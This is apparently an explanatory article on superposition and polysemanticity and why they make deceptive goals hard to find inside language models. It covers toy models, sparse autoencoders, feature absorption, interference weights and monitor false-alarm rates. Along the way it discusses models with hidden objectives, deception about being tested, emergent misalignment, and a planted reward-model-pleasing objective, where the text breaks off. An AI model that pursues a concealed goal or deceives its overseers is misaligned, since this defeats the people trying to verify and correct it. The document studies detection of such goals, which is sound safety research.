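# Superposition and polysemanticity as obstacles to finding deceptive goals inside AI models

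## How networks store more features than they have neurons

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process has adjusted step by step. Developers choose the training process and the data but not the weights, and nobody can yet tell from the weights of a modern language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Usually one can test the model instead, but testing is a poor guide if the model has a hidden goal, because it could give the same answers in every test as an honest model. The practical question is therefore whether one can look inside a model and see if it has a deceptive goal.

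Interpretability is the study of the internal mechanisms of AI models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists hidden intent among the cases that most call for this kind of study. Another such case is showing that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

Many neurons in a language model seem to do several unrelated things. This makes it hard to understand the network by describing what each neuron does, which is the natural place to start. The leading explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

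### Features, directions and neurons

A language model processes text in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The length of that list is the layer's width, written m. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". An inspector would like to know whether a particular model has a feature for "the answer I am giving is false".

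Most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the m numbers. When the input is French text, the activations contain some multiple of the French pattern, and a larger multiple means the feature is more strongly present. If several features are present at once, the activations are the sum of their scaled patterns.

A neuron is a single position in the list, in a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. In the experiments below, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Applying a function this way makes training more likely to align features with positions, and some neurons do end up responding to one clear feature, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. A language model applies no such function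 to the running total that all its layers read from and write to, so there is no reason to expect a single position in that total to mean anything.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in a vision model, for instance, fires on both poetry and dice. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Directions overlap unless they are at right angles, and a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. Overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature adds a false signal to the readings of features it overlaps with.

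A network can tolerate overlap between features for two reasons. The number of directions at *almost* right angles to each other grows exponentially with m, so the overlaps can be small. Most features are also sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so they rarely interfere with each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use themselves as an example in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Language models store information about several of them, but their names presumably make up far less than one in a million of the tokens (words and word pieces) that a model processes, so reserving a neuron for each person would be wasteful.

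### A model small enough to check

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real model, so nobody can compare the number of features with the model's width. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves.

Their synthetic input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, so a value of S close to 1 makes the features sparse. Each feature i also has an importance Iᵢ. The model first compresses the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n:

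h = Wx

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The model then tries to recover the original list with the same matrix turned on its side, plus an adjustable constant (a bias) for each feature:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

So the reading of feature i measures how far h points along Wᵢ, adds the bias bᵢ, and cuts off anything negative. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared errors small, with errors on important features counting for more:

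L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

For comparison the researchers trained the same model without the ReLU. This linear model always keeps the m most important features, each at right angles to the others, and drops the rest. Its loss comes down to two terms that pull against each other:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

The first term shrinks as a feature's direction approaches full length, while the second grows with every overlap between directions, positive or negative. In the linear model, representing an extra feature always raises the second term by at least as much as it lowers the first, no matter how sparse the features are.

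The ReLU removes some of the interference between features. Suppose only one feature is active. Any other feature whose direction points partly the opposite way gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct value. Negative interference therefore adds no error on such inputs, and a slightly negative bias can push small positive interference below zero too. Errors remain on inputs where several features are active together. For very sparse features those inputs are rare, so the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with one active feature or none.

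The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case exactly. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number, with the first stored as +1 and the second as −1. A ReLU readout recovers both features correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel and both read as absent. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is fifty times smaller. A linear readout of the same number never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

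Ordinary training produces these solutions. In a model with twenty features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the ReLU model behaved like the linear one when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, overlapping the less important ones first and the most important ones only later. A model with five features in two dimensions shows the same progression. When the features are dense, it represents two of them, at right angles. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

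### Three outcomes, with sharp borders

Training this model can drop a feature, store it in an overlapping direction, or give it a dimension of its own. The researchers mapped when each outcome occurs, using two features and one dimension. They varied both the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, with importance ranging from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They also calculated the loss of each candidate arrangement directly and mapped which was best. Both maps show distinct regions with abrupt borders. On the calculated map, the borders are abrupt because the loss curves of two arrangements cross there, and the best arrangement switches from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, and melting ice is a familiar example.

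Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of the work, with some differences, and their comments were published alongside the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the map looks quite different when the ReLU is replaced with another activation function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that one of the transitions is smooth. He also found an arrangement missing from the original map, in which two important and frequent features point the same way and the readout cannot separate them. The position and sharpness of the borders therefore depend on the details of the set-up.

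In a larger version of the model, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features form opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with each shape at right angles to the others. Features that occur together tend to get directions at right angles, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite ones. Elhage and his co-authors thought the geometry almost too elegant to be true, and expected it to carry over to real networks less well than the overlap itself.

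### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. The numbers that follow are a worked illustration, not figures from the paper.

Five features can be represented by directions A, B, C, D and E in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart in that order around the circle. Each direction has a squared length of 1.447, and each feature has a bias of −0.447. Neighbours, such as A and B, overlap by 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447. Features that are not neighbours, such as A and C, overlap by 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171.

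Now suppose only A is active, with value 1. Its own reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours B and E each pick up 0.447 of interference, which the bias cancels. C and D come out negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The readout therefore recovers all five feature values correctly from two numbers.

With two features active it does make mistakes:

| Active, with value 1 | A reads | B reads | C reads | D reads | E reads |
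|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors are worst in the last row, where A and C are present and B is absent. A and C each get 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447, which is below zero, so both read as absent. B lies between them and gets 0.447 from each. The bias cancels one of these contributions, so B still reads 0.447.

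If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the rate Elhage and colleagues used for their pentagons, two or more are active on about 2.3% of inputs. The average error therefore stays small, even though a single error can be total. A bias this large also wipes out weak signals, since a lone feature with a value below about 0.31 reads as zero. Trained pentagons have a less negative bias, which lets some noise through.

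### Computing with features that overlap

Storage would be less of an obstacle if the network had to unpack its features into separate neurons before using them, because an inspector could examine them at that point. The 2022 paper also tested whether the network has to do this, using a task that requires computation: returning the absolute value of each number in a list of positive and negative numbers.

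A ReLU network can compute an absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature. The researchers trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 features, so this method could handle only 20 of them. When features were active on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic, and the network still usefully approximated the absolute values. Ordinary gradient descent training had produced a network that could compute with features that shared neurons.

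In between, the same network contained both clean and mixed neurons. Many neurons had a primary feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with small weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would mistake it for a clean one. Earlier work on language models had found this same pattern.

The researchers also traced how one of these networks does this. One neuron takes in a first feature with weight 2 and a second with weight −½, then passes its result to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength, but the first leaks heavily into the second's output, while the second hardly leaks into the first's. Another neuron strongly suppresses the second output when the leak would do harm, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. As in the storage model, the network turns harmful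 positive interference into harmless negative interference.

Researchers disagree about how readily training finds such schemes. Shi and colleagues describe a series of studies on a similar task, with 100 features and 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network that scored better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and took this as a sign of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which had slightly mixed the features in the target, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean target. Under squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network learned a shared code, with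 each feature spread over 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron handling 10 to 12 features. Computation on overlapping features is clearly possible, and training sometimes finds it, but the solution it finds depends on the task and on how errors are scored.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one of the explanations for it.

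Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation gives each feature its own neuron again. In true superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature because there are more feature directions than neurons. For this reason, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition based on directions rather than neurons, under which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each of them to a stated accuracy.

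Polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied such networks. Random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron by chance, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

The research note *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* also describes cases in which the task itself leads neurons to mix features. A network with four neurons that learns to multiply x by y does so by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and taking the difference. Every neuron then responds to both x and y, even though four neurons are enough to represent two inputs separately. Arguably, x + y and x − y are the natural features here, and an observer who looks for x and y has picked the wrong ones. An observer of a language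 model can make the same mistake.

A technique that undoes a rotation may appear to solve polysemanticity while doing nothing about superposition, which is the harder problem.

### Do real language models use superposition?

Polysemantic neurons are common. The same note reports an attempt to have GPT-4 describe each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. A short description accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity in only 5,203 cases, under 2%. Some of the other neurons may have no pattern at all, rather than being polysemantic. A 2023 study of Pythia, a family of open language models, provides stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that small combinations of polysemantic neurons can pick out a concept cleanly even when the single neurons do not, as expected if features are directions.

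The toy model also fits several earlier observations of full-sized networks. Clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. In InceptionV1, the share of neurons that are polysemantic rises with depth, as features become more specific and therefore rarer. Neurons in the first layers of language models are extremely polysemantic, and they plausibly distinguish very rare cases, such as the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Elhage and colleagues compared these observations with their model after the fact, so the observations are consistent with the model but do not test it.

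Stronger support comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They have extracted millions of directions from layers with far fewer dimensions. Many of these directions are easier to interpret than neurons, and Barez and colleagues note that changing some of them changes the model's behavior.

The last step of a language model, called the head, scores every token in the vocabulary and has a direction for each one. If tokens are treated as features, the features are easy to count, and they outnumber the dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued from a toy model that interference from such overlap should make a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/m (an exponent of 1), where m is the number of dimensions. In open language models they measured an exponent of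 0.91 ± 0.04. Shi and colleagues regard the match as only suggestive because it concerns the head alone and depends on counting tokens as features, and because nobody has yet shown that interference drives the loss.

However, Barez and colleagues write that in large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question, for the reasons above, and neither do the autoencoder results, because the same methods can find interpretable directions in a network that has no superposition. Even the interpretability of a direction is weak evidence. When Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that most strongly excite a given direction, they found coherent themes about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. Some of what language models represent also does not seem to lie along single directions, but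 on curves or in subspaces of several dimensions, so counting directions would give the wrong number of features.

These objections stem from a difficulty that the toy model was built to avoid. Showing superposition requires a list of the model's features, and nobody has that list for a trained language model. Most researchers still take superposition as their working assumption, and it probably explains a good part of the polysemanticity they see. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of that polysemanticity comes from superposition rather than from rotation or accidents of training.

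## Why overlapping features make a deceptive goal hard to find

To rule out deception, a developer must show that none of a model's features, including those nobody thought to look for, leads it to deceive people deliberately. If each feature had its own neuron, an inspector could work towards this by checking the neurons one at a time. In superposition, features share neurons, so going through the neurons doesn't give the inspector a full list of features. The inspector can still report that none of the features examined so far leads to deception, but cannot tell how many are left.

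*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) uses the name "enumerative safety" for certifying a model feature by feature. In its simplest form, a model passes only if every feature is understood, safe and suited to the task. Elhage and colleagues gave this kind of check as a main practical reason to study superposition.

A full list of feature directions would also let an inspector undo the overlap. Compressed sensing is a technique for recovering many values, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. Given the directions, it could usually convert a layer's activations into those of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore count any method that finds all the feature directions as a solution to superposition.

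### Understanding deception and having a deceptive goal

Any capable model needs some representation of deception to follow a spy novel or recognise a phishing email, so a developer could not truthfully claim that the model has no deception feature. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues suggest the narrower claim that the deception features take no part in specific circuits. A circuit is a group of features, and the weights connecting them, that carries out one job. For instance, a developer might want to show that no deception feature feeds into the circuit that produces the model's reports about its own work.

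Evidence from a real model supports the distinction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, applied sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the directions the autoencoders learned, called latents, represented deception and power seeking, and changing these latents changed the model's outputs in the expected ways. But the researchers warned that the mere existence of such latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that further work needs to study when they become active.

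Even strong activity does not show that the model is using a feature to produce its answer. The same researchers gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and removed the active latents one at a time. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most to the answer, but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation strength. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten that mattered most. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows how someone who inspects only the most active latents can miss those that matter most to the answer.

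A deceptive goal is a fact about how the model uses its features. It might be a circuit that makes the model more likely to state falsehoods when it represents that nobody will check. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe (a classifier that reads one named property from the activations) supports a claim near the bottom. The claim that a model has a deceptive goal belongs near the top, where researchers must intervene on the feature and measure how behaviour changes.

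The narrower claim still depends on a complete list of the deception features and the paths from them into the circuit, and superposition makes both hard to find in full.

### Which steps of a search fail

Reading neurons one by one fails when the neurons are polysemantic. In a vision model whose neurons each represent one feature, an inspector can break down the activations for a dog's head into a floppy ear, golden fur and a snout. In a language model, a deception feature may contribute only slightly to each of many neurons that respond most strongly to something else. *Securing the Future of GenAI* notes that looking at groups of neurons helps. But a layer with 4,096 neurons has over eight million pairs alone, and each pair can combine in any proportion.

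Another method is to find one interpretable direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next in what remains. This works when directions are at right angles, because removing one leaves the others untouched. When they overlap, removing one also removes part of every feature that overlaps it. In the earlier pentagon, removing A leaves a single line, on which B and C point one way and D and E the other, so the inspector can no longer tell B from a stronger C. A layer of width 4,096 also has nothing left to search after 4,096 removals, even if it stored a million features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the same problem for editing, where changing one feature inevitably disturbs others that share its directions.

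An inspector could instead collect known examples of deceptive behaviour and check whether a new input produces similar activations. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues warn that superposition makes this measure misleading, because unrelated features can have positive overlaps. A new input may score as similar to the deceptive examples without sharing any feature with them.

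#### Tracing circuits

Overlap also makes circuits hard to trace through the weights. The connection between two features depends on how much the direction one layer writes overlaps with the direction a later layer reads. When feature directions overlap, almost every pair of features has some connection, whether or not it is useful. For example, the 2022 storage model only has to copy each feature to its own output, so the connection between neighbours in the pentagon is not useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights.

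An inspector may not be able to filter out interference by ignoring small weights. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that useful weights and interference weights covered much the same range of sizes, so no size cut-off separates them. An inspector could instead test each weight by deleting it and measuring the loss, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, and ten million features give 10¹⁴ pairs. The researchers describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

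A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), found the effect in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The study rewrote the model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths normally outweigh this connection, and when it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse. Someone reading the weights alone would have taken it for something the model had learned.

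Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of connections that least affected the output while barely raising the loss, but their sampling suggested that tens of millions of the remaining connections help the model. They conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading a whole network's circuits.

Filtering carries an extra risk in a search for deception because the filter scores each connection by its average effect over ordinary text. A circuit that acts on one input in a million could score as low as noise and be removed with it. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, argue that interpretability tools should come with limits on how much the discarded detail can matter. They propose a research agenda that borrows methods from physics, but do not yet have a tool that provides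 such limits.

Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, or at least give them much less attention, but they are not fully convinced. The argument for ignoring them is that training does not favor these weights, so a goal learned in training should be in the useful ones. However, interference weights do affect outputs, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Interference could therefore make a model behave badly even if it has no bad goal.

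#### Studying a narrow set of inputs

Elhage and colleagues argue that safety needs an account of a model that holds for all inputs, including kinds absent from training. An inspector who studied one kind of input at a time could miss some of the overlap. In the toy models, features that occur together often have directions at right angles, so the features within a narrow topic may look cleanly separated even if they overlap with features that become active elsewhere. The inspector could also miss the deception itself. A model might handle routine programming questions honestly and deceive only when it finds a chance to avoid oversight, and a complete account of the programming questions would leave out the features involved in that deception.

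### How bad is the noise?

An invented example gives a sense of scale. A layer has a width of 4,096. Each feature has a random direction of length 1, and 100 features are active with value 1 on each input. The inspector knows the direction for deception and measures how far the activations point along it.

Two random directions in this space typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. The 100 overlaps partly cancel, so the noise in the reading has a standard deviation of

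√100 / 64 ≈ 0.156

The reading is therefore about 0 ± 0.156 when deception is absent and 1 ± 0.156 when it is present. If deception occurs in one input per million, the results depend heavily on where the inspector sets the alarm:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per true case | True cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 690 | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | about 4 | 97% |
| 0.8 | about 0.15 | 90% |

At a threshold of 0.5, an investigator would look through almost 700 false alarms for each true case. At 0.8, most alarms are real. So interference is manageable when the direction is known and the overlaps are random. But with 400 active features instead of 100, the noise doubles, and a threshold of 0.8 gives about 5,200 false alarms per true case. In the original set-up with 100 active features, the same threshold catches only about 3% of cases if the deception feature has a value of 0.5 when active.

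Cosine similarity does much worse on the same numbers. If two inputs share only the deception feature, this raises the similarity of their activations by 0.01. Random overlaps among the other features move it up or down by about 0.016, which can easily hide the match. Averaging over many deceptive examples reduces the noise, but the average also contains anything else the examples share, such as topic or style.

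The search is harder when the inspector does not know the deception direction at all. Random guessing will not work, because the chance that a random direction overlaps with it by even 0.5 is below one in 10²⁵⁰. The inspector needs a clue about where to look, such as labelled examples or a method that learns directions from the activations. Interference matters here mainly because it spoils the simple ways of getting that clue.

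### When the overlaps are not random

The calculation treats interference as noise with no pattern. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) accept this for sparse, largely unrelated features, but real features often occur together. They trained a version of the 2022 storage model on the word statistics of real text, with 10,000 common words as the features. The network gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the training penalised large weights.

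This differs from the 2022 result that features occurring together tend to get directions at right angles. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The earlier experiments used features correlated in pairs, whereas in real text a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, and a network can save space by building those patterns into its directions. *Spectral Superposition* makes a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, in which features share dimensions because the relationship between them matters.

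Features for related concepts, such as fraud, secrecy and lying characters in fiction, are likely to overlap with a deception feature. In the invented example, suppose three such features each overlap with the deception direction by 0.3. A news report about a fraud trial that activates all three gets a reading of about 0.9, even though the model isn't deceiving anyone. If one input in a thousand is like this, the threshold of 0.8 produces about 740 false alarms per true case, as many as the lower threshold did before. These alarms would also be harder to dismiss, because the flagged inputs do concern deception. Prieto and colleagues studied words in a small network, so their results don't measure how strongly a deception feature overlaps with related features in a large language model.

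Random directions don't protect against an unlucky combination of features either. Among a million features, some overlap with the deception direction more than others. An input that activated exactly the 100 with the largest positive overlaps would give a reading of about 6, and one that activated the 100 with the largest negative overlaps could completely hide a real case. Ordinary text is very unlikely to contain either combination, but a guarantee about every possible input would have to cover both. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the width must grow nearly quadratically with the number of active features. For 100 active features, that means a width on the order of 10,000, compared with 4,096 in the example.

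### When there is no single direction to find

A goal may also lack a direction of its own. Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o further on deliberately insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* builds on this finding by using sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training. It reports several "misaligned persona" features, and the one that most strongly controlled the behaviour represented a toxic persona.

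This is partly encouraging, because a single direction strongly controlled a broad change in behaviour. But several features were involved, and an inspector who searched only for features about insecure code could have missed the most important one. The answers were also openly malicious, so the result does not show that a concealed goal would be as easy to find.

A tendency to deceive could be even more diffuse, with many circuits each contributing a little. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful connections, which makes this conceivable, though their study covered next-token prediction, not goals. If a goal did take this form, even a perfect list of features would not contain an entry for it, and the inspector would have to work out what the features do together.

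### Does an audit need the whole list?

Arguably, this sets the standard too high. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective, a goal that the model pursues but does not disclose, doesn't need to understand every feature. One lead is enough if it points to an experiment that exposes the behaviour.

Researchers already search this way. The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had up to 34 million latents each, too many to inspect, so the researchers wrote prompts about a concept and kept the latents that were active on all of them. They then discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. In some cases a Claude model wrote the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good. Interference can add false leads to such a search, but the auditor can check each one by other means.

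The reply works for claims that something is present. If a lead helps an auditor show that a model has a particular hidden objective, unexamined features do not weaken that finding. The reply also works for a monitor that only has to catch most cases of a known kind of deception, provided someone has measured its error rates on realistic inputs.

Before releasing a model, a developer would most like to know that it has no hidden objective, but a search cannot prove this. A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search would be to find a hidden objective if there were one. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has one. If the search finds 80% of hidden objectives, an empty result lowers the suspicion to about 2%. If it finds only half of them, the suspicion falls to about 5%. Audits of models with planted objectives can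 estimate that success rate, but the estimate carries over only if goals that arise on their own are about as easy to find as planted ones. The claim that a model will never deceive anyone is stronger still, because it also covers goals that no search was designed to detect.

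## Recovering the features after training, and tests on planted objectives

If developers cannot read a finished model's features from its neurons, they can try to estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder. The list of directions the autoencoder learns is called its dictionary. It needs no labelled examples, so it could find a feature that nobody thought to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

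Let a be the activations of one layer on one token. The autoencoder first gives a value to each latent, or entry in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Ea + c)

Each row of the matrix E holds a pattern for one latent. The latent's value is how far the vector a points along that pattern, plus an adjustable constant. The ReLU leaves most latents inactive. In one dictionary described below, about 59 of some 16,000 latents are active on a typical token.

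The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value:

â = Dz + d

Column i of D is the direction of latent i, and d is another adjustable constant. Training changes E, D and the constants to make this loss small on average:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The developer sets its weight, λ. When there are more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents can reconstruct the vector a equally well, and the penalty favours those with little total activity. This fits the assumption that only a few of a model's features are active on any input. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents.

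If this worked perfectly, each feature of the model would have one latent, active exactly when the feature is. The dictionary would then be the full list of features needed to certify a model feature by feature. An inspector could work out what each latent stands for from the inputs that activate it, then switch the latent off and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested the method on invented features in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They assigned four features to perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with a second, the latents for those two no longer matched them. This failure comes from the sparsity penalty, and interference cannot explain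 it because none of the directions overlapped.

### Absorption

A model might have a general feature for deception and a specific one for deception about being tested. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so a faithful dictionary would have two active latents whenever the model deceives someone about being tested. The autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by building the general direction into the specific latent and leaving the general latent inactive on those inputs, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

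They also prove that it lowers the loss. Write g for the general direction and s for the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let each feature have the value 1 when present. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general latent responds to the pattern g − δs, and the specific latent has the direction s + δg. On an input with both features, the activations are g + s. The general latent then has the value 1 − δ, the specific latent has the value 1, and the reconstruction is

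(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

This is exact for every δ. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so training favours full absorption. Suppose that 1% of inputs involve deception about being tested and 2% involve other deception:

| Input | Share of inputs | Total activity without absorption | Total activity with full absorption |
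|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Other deception | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Deception about being tested | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Average penalty | | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The general latent now misses a third of all deceptive inputs, the ones an auditor would care about most. The usual check, reading the inputs that activate the latent, would not reveal this because all of those inputs do involve deception. The specific latent responds to the missing cases, but an inspector would have to find it separately and could easily label it "mentions of tests".

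Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using dictionaries that Google DeepMind had already published. They studied the first letter of a word because it is easy to check. One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it was not active on "short", even though the model can name that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. A probe had found a "starts with S" direction, and the "short" latent's cosine similarity with it was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

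Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off had almost no effect, so the model was using the absorbed information. Absorption appeared in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened.

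The general latent can weaken even when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. In another experiment with invented features, the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. The general latent still had a value of only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when the general feature was alone. An alarm threshold set on ordinary cases of deception could miss these weaker readings.

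Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents, and concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not solve the problem. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue, more optimistically, that a growing dictionary with a suitable number of active latents recovers the most common features first and eventually holds both the general and the specific ones. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers and do not write replies. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. On three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), the two largest sizes gave the best recovery at every level, and some general features that had faded as the dictionary grew came back.

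So absorption may arise partly because dictionaries are still too small. This would be less reassuring for rare features, because if dictionaries recover the most common features first, a feature that is active only when a model detects a chance to deceive its overseers would be among the last to appear.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction is also imperfect, and the remainder a − â can affect the model's output. Chanin and colleagues added it back during their experiments so that inserting the autoencoder would not change the model's answers. Engels and colleagues found that the remainder has structure, and that not all of it breaks down into a sum of directions, so an inspector can't ignore it as noise. It could contain a deception feature that no latent represents.

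A dictionary can also score well without capturing the model's features. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations, such as how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. A high score may show that a latent is useful for some purpose, but it is weak evidence that the latent matches something the model represents.

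An auditor who already knows what to look for can often do better with a probe than with a dictionary latent. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet and compared it with the closest latent, and no dictionary matched the probes. In dictionaries with few active latents, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while dictionaries with many active latents caught more words and raised more false alarms. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025) compared latents with simple baselines on many more named concepts, and neither found that latents did better overall.

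These comparisons favour probes by design, because someone has already named the concept and labelled the examples. They are a fair test for monitoring a known kind of deception, and a probe is probably the better choice there. But the main reason to use a dictionary is that it might contain a concept nobody had thought of, and a benchmark of named concepts cannot measure how often that happens.

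Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights into components, rather than its activations as an autoencoder does. This might suit a search for goals, because the weights determine how the model uses its features. Shi and colleagues list it as one of four families of recovery methods, along with probes, dictionaries, and networks trained to imitate part of the model's computation. None of the audits below relied on it.

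### Four teams and a planted objective

One way to test whether hidden objectives can be found is to plant one in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in imitation of human judges.

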